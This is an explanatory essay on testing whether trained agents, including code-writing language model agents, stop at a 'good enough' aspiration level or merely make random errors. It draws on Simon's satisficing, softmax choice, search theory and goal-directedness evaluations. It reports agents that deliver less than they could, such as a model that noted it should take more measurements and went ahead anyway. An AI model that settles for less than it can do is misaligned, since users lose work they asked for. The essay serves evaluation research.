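# How to test whether a trained agent has an aspiration level or is only making random errors

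## Aspiration levels, maximizing and random error

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and does better or worse depending on its choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. A trained agent is a program that learned how to choose through training, rather than following rules that somebody wrote down. Language models that write and test software are an example. Agents often achieve less than they could, and researchers have two long-standing explanations for this. One is satisficing, in which the agent has an aspiration level, a value it treats as good enough, and stops looking for something better once it reaches that level. The other is noisy maximization, in which the agent aims at the best option but misses it at random, less often when a miss would lose more value.

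A user gives an agent a slow program and asks for the fastest version possible. The agent rewrites one loop, measures a twofold speed-up and reports that it is finished. Another rewrite would have made the program three times as fast. The difference between the best possible result and the one the agent achieved is its shortfall, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If the agent treats a twofold speed-up as good enough, the user might get a better result by demanding a threefold one. If the agent tried for the fastest version but made an error, running it several times and keeping the best result might be enough.

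### Simon's proposal

Satisficing goes back to Herbert Simon. The economic theory of his day assumed a person who knows the available alternatives, can rank every outcome, and can compute which alternative leads to the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replied that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a much cruder valuation, in which the agent gives each outcome a value of either 1 for satisfactory or 0 for unsatisfactory. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists already called such a boundary an aspiration level, a term that Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace to German work of 1931.

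Simon also proposed that the agent examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A seller who finds an offer of $16,000 satisfactory accepts it and never learns whether $25,000 would have come the week after. Simon expected the objection that any rational seller prefers $25,000. He answered that the seller may never have both offers at once. He also argued that if each further dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, a two-valued scale may be a fair approximation to the seller's real preferences.

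An aspiration level saves the agent a lot of computation because it can accept a good option without checking whether a better one exists. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal variations. In two positions that he tried, he could reduce the number to examine to fewer than a hundred by looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position.

The result of this procedure depends on the order of the search, which matters to anyone trying to detect the procedure. Simon admitted that in chess he could not predict which of several satisfactory moves a player would choose, because no theory predicted the order in which players examine them. With an aspiration level of twofold, the programming agent stops at the loop rewrite if it tries that first. If it tries the better rewrite first, it stops at threefold and looks like a perfect maximizer.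 Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) make the same point in *A simple satisficing model* about a traveller who takes the first acceptable restaurant, which may also be the best in the city.

Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in a second paper, in 1956, where he asked how little machinery an organism needs to survive while it searches for food and meets its other needs. In a passage from his autobiography, reproduced in Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life*, he compares the idea with natural selection, in which survivors have to be fitter than the competitors that lose but not as fit as possible. The needs of the organism in the 1956 paper had no common measure, so an agent may hold several aspiration levels at once. As Artinger and colleagues explain, a house buyer can have one for price and another for floor size without converting square metres into money. The programming agent could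 likewise require code to run twice as fast, use no more memory and pass every test.

The aspiration level can also change. Simon suggested that it rises when the agent finds satisfactory alternatives easily and falls when the agent has difficulty finding them. The German economist Reinhard Selten later developed this idea into a theory of aspiration adaptation.

Whether satisficing is a defect depends on the problem. Artinger and colleagues distinguish problems in which the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities from problems in which it cannot know them or cannot compute the best choice. Satisficing usually does worse than optimizing on the first kind, but it can do better on the second. Most sizable programs have more possible rewrites than anyone could enumerate, so a programming agent that stops at a good one is not obviously behaving foolishly, even if a better one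 is found later.

### Maximizing with errors

Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, compares how a satisficer and a maximizer buy a car. The satisficer lists what the car must have and buys the first one that meets the list. If no car does, the satisficer goes back and buys the best one on the lot. The maximizer inspects every car and buys the one it values most. A pure maximizer that had examined both rewrites would never deliver the twofold version, so explaining the shortfall by maximizing requires assuming that the agent also makes errors.

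The standard way to add it is the softmax rule. Each option receives a probability proportional to exp(value / temperature), so that

probability of option i = exp(v_i / T) / [exp(v_1 / T) + exp(v_2 / T) + … + exp(v_n / T)],

where v_i is the value of option i and the temperature T sets how random the choices are. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Many authors write the rule with the inverse of the temperature and call that number the rationality parameter. As it runs from zero to infinity, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, choice goes from completely random to perfectly optimal.

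One can read the rule as a model of misjudgement. Suppose the agent estimates the value of each option with an independent random error, then picks the option with the highest estimate. If the errors follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the choices follow the softmax rule exactly. On this reading, the programming agent did compare the two rewrites, but an error in its estimates made the slower one seem better.

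In a simpler model of error, the agent lapses with a fixed probability, picking an option at random, and otherwise picks the best one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the epsilon-greedy rule. The table applies both models to an agent that can leave the program as it is, double its speed or triple it, where the value of each option is its speed-up factor.

| Version delivered | Softmax, temperature 0.5 | Softmax, temperature 1 | Lapses in 30% of choices |
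|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Twice as fast | 12% | 24% | 10% |
| Three times as fast | 87% | 67% | 80% |

Under the softmax rule, the more value a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it. During a lapse, the agent's choice doesn't depend on the values, so it leaves the program unchanged as often as it doubles the program's speed.

The models also differ in how they respond when an option disappears. If the threefold version is removed, the twofold version becomes the lapsing agent's best option. The agent delivers it 85% of the time, so the ratio between "twice as fast" and "unchanged" rises from 1 to nearly 6. For the softmax agent at temperature 1, the ratio stays at about 2.7. Pitis treats this stability, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the main reason to prefer the softmax rule, and proves that softmax is the only rule that satisfies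 it together with some further conditions on preferences.

The softmax temperature is hard to use as evidence because it has no meaning apart from the scale of the values. Expressing speed-ups in percent instead of as fractions multiplies every value by 100, and a temperature 100 times higher then gives exactly the same choice probabilities. Observed choices can therefore be used to estimate only the ratio of value scale to temperature, and a reported temperature of 0.5 is meaningless unless the units of value are specified.

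The other complication is that the softmax rule counts near-copies as separate options. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the ten paraphrases about 91% of the probability in total and the one distinct reply about 9%. In the speed-up case, suppose there are ten slightly different ways to write the twofold version and only one way to write the threefold version. At temperature 0.5, the agent would then deliver the twofold result 57% of the time, compared with 12% in the table. It would stop at twofold in most runs without having an aspiration level, merely because there are more ways to write that version. Choice modellers deal with this by grouping similar options and applying the rule within and between the groups, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

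### Trained policies and the amortization gap

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that random noise cannot explain all the ways people fall short of the best choice. The objection applies with some force to trained agents, which can fall short because of how neural networks produce their choices.

A policy is the rule that leads from what an agent observes to what it does next, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In a trained policy, a neural network supplies the rule. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters over a great many situations to raise the reward. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed, and the network turns each new situation directly into an action, without searching for the best action in that situation. Researchers call this amortization because the optimization happens once, in training, and its computation is spread over every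 later use. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) gives an example in which a learned policy took 0.65 milliseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time that a standard step-by-step optimizer needed to solve the same problem from scratch.

The agent gains this speed by giving up some accuracy. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) defines the amortization gap for policies as follows. Let J be the training objective, which is expected reward with an adjustment that keeps the policy from becoming too narrow. Let π_φ be the policy that the network outputs, and let π̂ be the best policy of the same general form. Then J(π_φ) ≤ J(π̂), and the gap is the difference between the two. It arises because a single set of parameters has to serve every situation, and because the network gets feedback on its outputs only during training, after it has produced them.

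Marino and colleagues show the gap for a simulated one-legged robot. In one state, the network proposed a movement far from the best one. They then trained a different kind of network, which receives feedback on its first proposal and revises it over several steps, and its final proposal was close to the best one. The first network's final score was only slightly lower, though. The main harm was that it tried fewer of the good movements while learning. We cannot tell from experiments on simulated robots how large the gap is in an agent that writes software.

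Such an agent writes code, runs it, measures the result and tries again. Its decision to continue or stop is also an output of the network, shaped by training. Suppose that in training, rewriting a loop usually produced a twofold gain and further work seldom improved on that. The agent may then stop at a twofold gain here too, even though a threefold gain was possible for this program.

One can call that an error. Training pushed the network towards the fastest program, but the network only approximates what a full search would find, and the approximation was off for this program. One can equally say that the network has come to treat a twofold gain as good enough, since it stops at about the level that was rewarded before. The gap fits both descriptions, because it measures how much value the agent loses and not whether the agent would also stop at twofold on other programs. An error also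 need not be random. A network can make the same mistake every time it is given the same program, whereas under the softmax rule each miss is a fresh random draw.

### One result, two explanations

The user has seen the agent stop at a twofold speedup once, which fits both accounts. Under the satisficing account, the agent is certain to stop there if its aspiration level is above the original speed and no higher than twofold, and if it finds the loop rewrite first. Under noisy maximization with a temperature of 1, the agent stops at twofold in about one run out of four, so seeing it happen once is unremarkable.

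Most of the satisficing account's four-to-one advantage comes from choosing the aspiration level and the order of search after seeing the result. The advantage shrinks under a more cautious version of the account. Sandorf and colleagues model both a maximizer and a satisficer, and let the satisficer's threshold vary randomly too, so that the probability of accepting an option of value v is 1 / (1 + exp(τ − v)), where τ is the average threshold. For a threshold of 1.5 and an option worth 2, this probability is 62%. For the maximizer facing ten variants of the twofold version at temperature 0.5, the figure is 57%, and a single run cannot distinguish the two. The two accounts are also not exclusive, since an agent in their model can have an aspiration level and still make random errors around it.

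More results of the same kind may not help. Dean explains why final choices alone are a poor test of satisficing. If the agent always searches in the same order, its choices look exactly like those of a maximizer with different preferences, one that ranks the satisfactory options by their place in the search order. If the order can change from one choice to the next, satisficing fits any set of choices, because every option could have been satisfactory and the agent could have taken the first it met. A tester of programming agents is somewhat better off than an economist watching shoppers, because speed is measurable and the user has stated what the agent should pursue. But this rules out the explanation of different preferences only if the agent really pursues speed, and the order of search is still unknown.

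The tester must therefore know what to look for beyond the final result. An aspiration level here means a regularity in behaviour. Across a range of tasks, the agent keeps working while its result is below some value and stops once it reaches that value, and it stops because it has reached the value rather than because of, say, the cost of carrying on (which would be priced stopping). This regularity might come from a stored number 2 that the network compares with each measurement, or from many small learned habits that no one could identify as a threshold.

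This behavioural definition is looser in one respect than what Simon wanted. Artinger and colleagues stress that he cared about how people actually decide and disagreed with the economist Milton Friedman's view that a theory needs only to predict well. The definition still leaves room for evidence about the process, such as which versions the agent tried, in what order, and what it had measured when it stopped. Simon also did not think that one must open up an organism to describe how it behaves. In *The Psychology of Thinking* he argued that an ant may be a simple system in its dealings with its surroundings, however complicated its cells are, because microscopic details may make little difference to what it does.

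## Setting out what each explanation predicts

A tester who chooses an aspiration level after seeing the results can make satisficing fit almost any of them. The first task is therefore to write down the rival explanations, and what each one predicts, before collecting data. Aspiration levels and random errors are not the only candidates. An agent that stops at a twofold speed-up may have judged that further work would cost more than it gained. It may have a habit of trying five rewrites and then reporting, or a twofold speed-up may simply be the best it can do. That makes five explanations, each with a short rule:

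- Aspiration level: stop at the first result worth at least A.
- Noisy maximization: aim at the best option and miss it at random, less often when the miss would lose more.
- Priced stopping: stop when the expected gain from another attempt is smaller than its cost.
- Fixed effort budget: stop after N attempts, whatever they have produced.
- Capability ceiling: deliver the best result within reach, which for this agent is no better than the one observed.

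Predictions are hardest to work out for a maximizer that stops early because searching reduces its reward. Such an agent can behave exactly like one with an aspiration level.

### Where a maximizer with search costs stops

Suppose an agent looks at offers one at a time, pays a cost c for each look, and can always go back to an offer it saw earlier. The best offer so far is worth r. If the next offer, x, turns out to be better, the agent gains x − r. If it turns out to be worse, the agent keeps r and gains nothing. Another look is worth its cost as long as the average of this gain, E[max(x − r, 0)], is larger than c. The average gain shrinks as r rises, since a good offer is harder to improve on, so there is one value of r at which the agent is indifferent between looking and stopping:

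c = E[max(x − r, 0)].

This r is the reservation value. Working backwards from the last offer, Dean shows that the agent can use the same r at every step. If its best offer is below r, one more look raises its expected net payoff, even if it stops straight afterwards. If its best offer is above r, the agent would stop after the next look whatever it found, and that single look would lower its expected net payoff.

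Take offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A new offer beats r with probability (100 − r)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (100 − r)/2 on average. The equation becomes

c = (100 − r)² / 200.

At a cost of 2 per draw, (100 − r)² is 400, so r is 80. The maximizer takes the first offer of 80 or more, and so does a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80. Both look at five offers on average and accept one worth 90 on average. The two agents will look the same under these conditions, however many runs the tester records.

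Economists have long known about this equivalence. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon recalled that George Stigler's 1961 paper on search, which used the example of buying a second-hand car, set the cost of search equal to its marginal return. Simon said he had shown the same thing in 1956 for a person selling a house. He objected that this calculation requires the agent to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for it. In *When and how to satisfice* (2017), Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, who cite Stigler and McCall (1970) on search theory, remark that one could call the maximizer's stopping value its aspiration level. For testing, it is better to use separate names, because a maximizer's stopping value depends on costs and payoffs and should change when they do.

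If all payoffs are multiplied by 4 and the cost stays at 2, the offers run from 0 to 400, the equation becomes (400 − r)² / 800 = 2, and r is 360, or 90 in the original units. The maximizer becomes choosier and looks at ten offers on average, while an agent with a fixed aspiration level still stops at 80. If the cost is also multiplied by 4, r is 320, which is 80 in the original units, and neither agent's threshold has changed.

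Multiplying both the payoffs and the costs by the same number is a useful control. If the agent then stops at a different point, it is not just trading payoffs against costs, and may be reacting to the size of the numbers. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number leaves its optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. There are two exceptions. A noisy maximizer with a fixed temperature makes fewer errors when all the values are four times as large. The derivation also assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk, so an agent that becomes more cautious with larger sums could stop earlier under the control without having an aspiration level.

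The tester also has to decide whether the aspiration level would apply to the result or to the payoff. For a programming agent, the result is a speed-up and the payoff is what the agent receives for it. If the tester quadruples the payoff for every speed-up, nothing changes for an agent that treats a twofold speed-up as good enough. An agent that treats 80 points as good enough will now settle for an offer worth 20 points in the original units, so its stopping value falls in those units. No maximizer's stopping value would fall in response to this change.

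### When the options differ

So far every look has drawn from the same pool, but a programming agent may have to choose among different rewrites, some promising and some unlikely to work. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem by giving each source of offers its own reservation value. The agent tries sources in descending order of reservation value and stops when its best result so far exceeds the reservation value of every untried source. For a source that is worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the reservation value, ignoring delays, is r = R − c/p.

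Suppose one rewrite is worth 90 with probability 0.5, another is worth 100 with probability 0.1, and each attempt subtracts 2 from the agent's payoff. Their reservation values are 86 and 80. The agent tries the more likely one first and stops if it works. If it fails, the agent tries the other, and the lowest value it would accept falls from 86 to 80. Weitzman points out that acceptance levels fall during a search because the agent uses up the best opportunities first. A tester who sees an agent become less demanding therefore cannot conclude that failure has lowered its aspirations.

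The order of attempts can also mislead, because an agent that begins with a rewrite that is unlikely to work is not necessarily making an error. Weitzman describes a firm with two possible research projects. The first costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The firm does slightly better by starting with the second (an expected 56.3 against 55.9), even though the first is better on cost, speed, average saving and risk. This is because if the second project succeeds, the firm doesn't have to pay for the first.

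The reservation value depends only on the offers above it, so changing the offers below it makes an unusually clean test. If every offer below 80 became worthless, the average offer would fall from 50 to 18, but the maximizer would still stop at 80. An agent that sets its aspiration level by the average of the offers it has seen would lower that level.

### The predictions

The table gives the predictions for five changes to the conditions, made one at a time, assuming that the aspiration level, the temperature and the effort budget stay fixed.

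| Explanation | Higher stakes | Dearer search | Longer deadline | Better option set | More capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level | Same stopping value | Same stopping value | Same stopping value | Same stopping value, reached sooner | Same stopping value, reached sooner |
| Noisy maximization | Fewer misses | No change | No change, unless time improves its estimates | Result follows the best option | Fewer misses |
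| Priced stopping | Higher stopping value | Lower stopping value | Same stopping value, if it can return to earlier results | Higher stopping value | Higher stopping value, if attempts become cheaper or better |
| Fixed effort budget | Same effort and result | Same effort and result | Same effort and result | Same effort, better result | Same effort, better result |
| Capability ceiling | No change | No change | No change | Better result only if the new options are within reach | Better result |

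If raising the stakes doesn't change the agent's behavior, the result counts against noisy maximization and priced stopping, but it fits the other three rows (an aspiration level, an effort budget and a capability ceiling). If the agent does respond, a larger penalty on search helps to separate the two remaining explanations. A priced stopper gives up sooner, while a noisy maximizer choosing among options it already has doesn't change its choices, because a penalty that applies equally to every option cancels out of the softmax rule. The softmax rule also predicts the size of the response to stakes. With the three program versions used earlier and a temperature of 1, doubling the payoffs raises the share of runs that deliver the fastest version from 67% to 87%, and quadrupling them raises it to 98%.

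A better option set can mislead a tester who looks only at average results. Suppose the offers now run from 0 to 120 and the search cost stays at 2. An agent that weighs the search cost raises its stopping threshold from 80 to 98. An agent with an aspiration level still stops at 80, but the average offer it accepts rises from 90 to 100 because the offers above 80 are now better. The tester therefore needs to record the offers that the agent turned down as well as the ones it accepted. The new option set also has to contain better or more widely spread offers, not just more of them, because the number of offers has no effect on the reservation value in Dean's derivation.

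Average effort is a poor guide for a similar reason. An agent that always draws five offers and keeps the best draws as many, on average, as one that waits for an offer of at least 80. But the five-offer agent will stop without an offer that high in a third of its runs, and in others it will keep drawing after it has found a 95.

The deadline column depends on whether the agent can return to offers it has passed up. If it can't, a maximizer becomes less choosy as time runs out. With one draw left, it can expect 50 minus the cost of 2, so it takes anything above 48. With two draws left, its threshold is about 60. Extending the deadline therefore raises its stopping value early in the search. Most programming agents can restore an earlier version of their code, so the entry in the table usually applies to them.

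The assumption most open to challenge is that the aspiration level is fixed. Hey and colleagues tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski in which the agent works out its aspiration levels from the costs. The agent knows only that the payoffs lie between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. It can pay k to find out whether any option reaches a level of its choosing, or pay a larger amount K to find the best option outright. It aims to minimize its largest possible regret. To do so, it sets each aspiration level halfway between the current bounds, at most M times, where M is log₂((U − L)/k) rounded down. With k = 2, M is five for payoffs between 0 and 100, and seven if those payoffs are multiplied by 4. If K is 15, the agent satisfices at the original payoffs but pays for the best option at the higher ones.

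Such an agent uses aspiration levels but still responds to stakes. Hey and colleagues gave 48 people 100 such problems each, and found that the theory was better at describing how people set their levels than at predicting when they would satisfice at all. A positive response to stakes is therefore evidence against a *fixed* aspiration level, but weaker evidence against levels that the agent recalculates. Simon suggested in his lecture that aspiration levels that adapt to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimal search with costs. If so, any difference should be easiest to see just after conditions change. A maximizer that has been told the new payoffs should adjust its choices at once, whereas an agent that learns its level from experience needs some experience of them first.

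### Capped utility

A maximizer can also gain nothing from anything better than A. Suppose an agent maximizes the expected value of min(value, A), so that value beyond A adds nothing. Once it has A for certain, it has no reason to continue, and it looks satisfied.

A capped maximizer differs from a satisficer, although their formulas look alike. As a contributor to the forum discussion *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer* explains, the capped maximizer applies the cap to each outcome and then takes the average. The satisficer discussed there takes the average first and accepts any action whose average is high enough. For example, one rewrite might double the program's speed for certain, while another triples it with probability 0.9 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.1, for an average of 2.8. An ordinary maximizer chooses the risky rewrite. A maximizer with a cap of 2 values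 the risky one at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 and chooses the safe one. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 2 for the average accepts whichever it comes across first.

The capped maximizer therefore still has work to do when it has probably reached A. The online essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a paperclip-making agent with a target of nine. A satisficer can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten, since that gives an expected nine. An agent that maximizes a bounded utility would keep recounting the paperclips it already has. Similarly, if a programming agent with capped utility measured a speed-up of 2.1 on a machine with unreliable timings, it would run the timing again or look for a safety margin. Giving the agent a quick way to check its result is a fair test, though a capped maximizer will also stop checking once reducing the remaining doubt isn't worth the effort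 of another check.

Search costs bring out another difference. For offers between 0 and 100 and a cap of 80, the reservation value solves

c = (80 − r)² / 200 + 0.2 × (80 − r),

where the second term covers the offers above 80, which all count as 80. The table below compares the three kinds of agent, with every stopping value in the original units.

| Agent | Cost of 2 | Payoffs × 4 | Cost × 4 | Both × 4 |
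|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level of 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Priced stopping | 80 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Priced stopping with a cap of 80 | 72 | 78 | 55 | 72 |

The capped agent stops short of its cap of 80 because there is little left to gain near it. Higher payoffs move it closer to 80 but never past it. A tester who tries only two payoff levels could easily mistake the rise from 72 to 78 for the behavior of an uncapped maximizer that stops when further gains aren't worth the effort, so it helps to include one very high payoff level, at which an uncapped maximizer would approach 100.

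### What behaviour leaves open

Even if the tester ran all of these experiments and learned exactly what the agent does in every situation, that would not be enough to determine what the agent is after. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's errors and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Every possible reward function is compatible with that policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

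At least three explanations of an agent that stops at a twofold speed-up make the same predictions for every experiment. The agent could want the fastest program but have a planner that stops too soon. It could have a perfect planner and a reward function that gives 1 for each action it actually takes and 0 for every other action. Or it could want the slowest program but have a planner that systematically does the opposite of what the agent wants.

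Preferring a simple description does not rule out the second and third. Armstrong and Mindermann found this when they measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and a reward function that approves of whatever the agent does adds hardly anything to that. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs. They also conjecture that for people, who have many biases, the description we would consider sensible is longer than these, because it has to specify in detail how the person falls short. An artificial agent with a single threshold might have a short sensible description, but the reversed one would be about as short.

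If the debate were only about thresholds, I think this would matter less for the five explanations than it may seem. An agent that stops at 80 after its payoffs quadruple has a different policy from one that moves to 90, and an experiment can tell them apart.

The theorem limits what the tester can conclude about the goal behind the policy. An agent that always stops at 80 may value a 95 but not look for it, or it may not value a 95 at all. To choose between these explanations, the tester needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the goal or the planner that cannot be drawn from observation alone.

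*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) sets out some candidate assumptions. One is that the agent plans in the same way on sufficiently similar tasks. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from task to task, but not an agent that does the opposite of what it wants. To rule out that agent, a tester can also assume that the agent is close to optimal, or that its goal is known on some of the tasks. The tester can often use the assumption of a known goal by training the agent on chosen payoffs. Stating the payoffs in an instruction is weaker, since the agent may not pursue what it is told to.

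Shah and colleagues then let a neural network learn the planner from data, in simulated navigation tasks. This sometimes recovered the goal better than assuming the wrong bias did, but the learned planner's errors outweighed the method's benefit. This is a reason to write down explicit rules and compare them, as the table does, but the rules have to include the right one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) warn that most methods for inferring goals assume some form of noisy optimality, and that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to wrong conclusions about the goal. If a satisficer delivers the twofold and threefold versions equally often, a tester who fits only the softmax rule will infer that it values them equally.

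When an agent's decision rule is known, observing the agent in different environments can reveal much about its reward function. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any environments needs only a few to recover an optimal agent's reward function, except for its scale and an added constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reaches a similar result with two suitably different environments, for agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness in their choices. But both results assume the decision rule, which is what a test for aspiration levels is meant to determine.

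The agent's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even an optimal agent with accurate beliefs about its training environment can be unpredictable in a new one. In the paper's example, a medical system has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients. If the patients also start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure, two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data lead to opposite treatments. The same problem arises in search. A maximizer that pays 0.5 per draw but believes no offer exceeds about 89.5 stops at 80, just like one that pays 2 and knows the true range. The tester can reduce this ambiguity by telling the agent the range of offers and asking what it expects from another draw.

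Another way to tell the explanations apart is to look at how the agent reaches its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player who matches Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. She makes the same bet either way, but in the first case her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and bets when they are good, while in the second it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and bets when they are bad. This method works only if the observer knows what the variables in the algorithm stand for, which is much harder to work out in a neural network than in a few lines of code.

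Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried both approaches on a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal square. They argue that a tester who looks only at behaviour can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of interest in the goal. They therefore also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks wrong on the real grid may be reasonable on the model's own map. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that neither method measures goals objectively, and that a good score shows only that a formal model fits the system. A tester can accept this, because the table only requires comparing how well five models fit.

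All five explanations may fail to fit. When Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. A bias towards keys is neither a threshold nor a random error, so a tester should decide in advance which results would count against all five explanations.

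## Showing that the agent could have done better

An agent that delivers a twofold speed-up because it cannot find anything faster has no aspiration level to detect. The tester therefore has to estimate the agent's capability ceiling, the best result it could reach using all its abilities, before interpreting a shortfall. People's results are a poor substitute for this estimate. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicating recent machine-learning papers from scratch. On three of the papers, people who had a doctorate in the field or were studying for one scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's model o1 scored 26.6%. The human score shows that better work was possible, but not that o1 could have done it.

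The simplest way to estimate what an agent can achieve is to run it several times and keep its best result. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen models eight times on each of 26 long engineering tasks. It scored the results on a scale where 0 is the agent's starting solution and 100 is an estimate of what current technology allows. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model, averaged 54.6, but its best run on each task averaged 68.3, so it can evidently produce better work than it usually does. However, the best of eight runs includes some luck. The method also fails when an agent stops at the same point every time, as one with a fixed aspiration level might. If all eight runs achieve exactly a twofold speed-up, for example, we can't tell from them whether the agent could have achieved a threefold one.

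### Measuring the abilities one at a time

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimated the ceiling from the parts of a task. They tested a model on each part separately, simulated the result that full use of those abilities would give, and compared it with what the model achieved on the whole task. They call the outcome goal-directedness:

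goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (ceiling − random).

All three quantities are averages over many runs, and "random" is the result of choosing actions at random. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the tester had underestimated the model's abilities.

The experiments take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that the model handles by typing commands. In the first task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. Each block is equally likely to be any height between 5 and 10 cm. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading each, a model would put a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging four readings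 of each would reduce that to about one time in twenty.

The ability that matters here is estimating a height. Everitt and colleagues tested it by asking for the height of a single block and recording the error in the answer. They then simulated the tower task as follows:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's errors in the separate test.
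3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest.
4. Record the true combined height of those two blocks.

The average over 10,000 repetitions is the ceiling. Picking two blocks at random from the same runs gives the random score.

Suppose that random pairs average 15.0 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm and the simulated ceiling is 17.5 cm. The score is (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.5 − 15.0) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The model achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability allowed, and fell 1 cm short of its ceiling. These heights are invented, but 15.0 and 17.5 are the true averages for a random pair and for the tallest pair out of five such blocks. This model must therefore measure almost perfectly when measuring is its only task. A second model might build equally tall towers but measure so badly in the separate test that its ceiling is also 16.5 cm. Its score would be 1, and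 its poor measuring would account for the full 1 cm difference between its average and the 17.5 cm that perfect measuring allows.

When chance and ceiling are close, a small error in the ceiling changes the score a lot. With three blocks, for example, the tallest pair averages only 16.25 cm. If a model's towers average 16.0 cm, its score is 0.8 with a ceiling of 16.25 cm but 1 with a ceiling of 16.0 cm, so an error of 0.25 cm can change whether the model seems to have held back. The score is more reliable on tasks where skill makes a large difference.

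Everitt and colleagues used three further tasks. In the first, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible, which requires generating arrangements, working out the tower heights and picking the best. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt it. The third adds the noisy measurements.

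### Abilities that models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and the newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities, and it was unclear from the data whether they fell short at all.

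Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead with a poor arrangement. But taking fewer measurements is not always a mistake. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of the two that looked tallest, and built the tallest tower possible. It had no reason to measure the short blocks again. The evidence that the models could have done better therefore comes from their towers, most of which were not the best available, rather than from how often they measured.

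The score also distinguishes agents that lack an ability from agents that have it but don't fully use it. When the whole task was to build a specified arrangement, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did it almost perfectly. When they also had to choose the arrangement, they did no better than the other models, so their scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the larger task, but they scored close to 1 because they made about as many in the separate tests.

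The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks collapsed during building and the model could either start again or give up. This suggests that the tendency to leave abilities unused depends more on the model than on the task, although all the tasks involved blocks.

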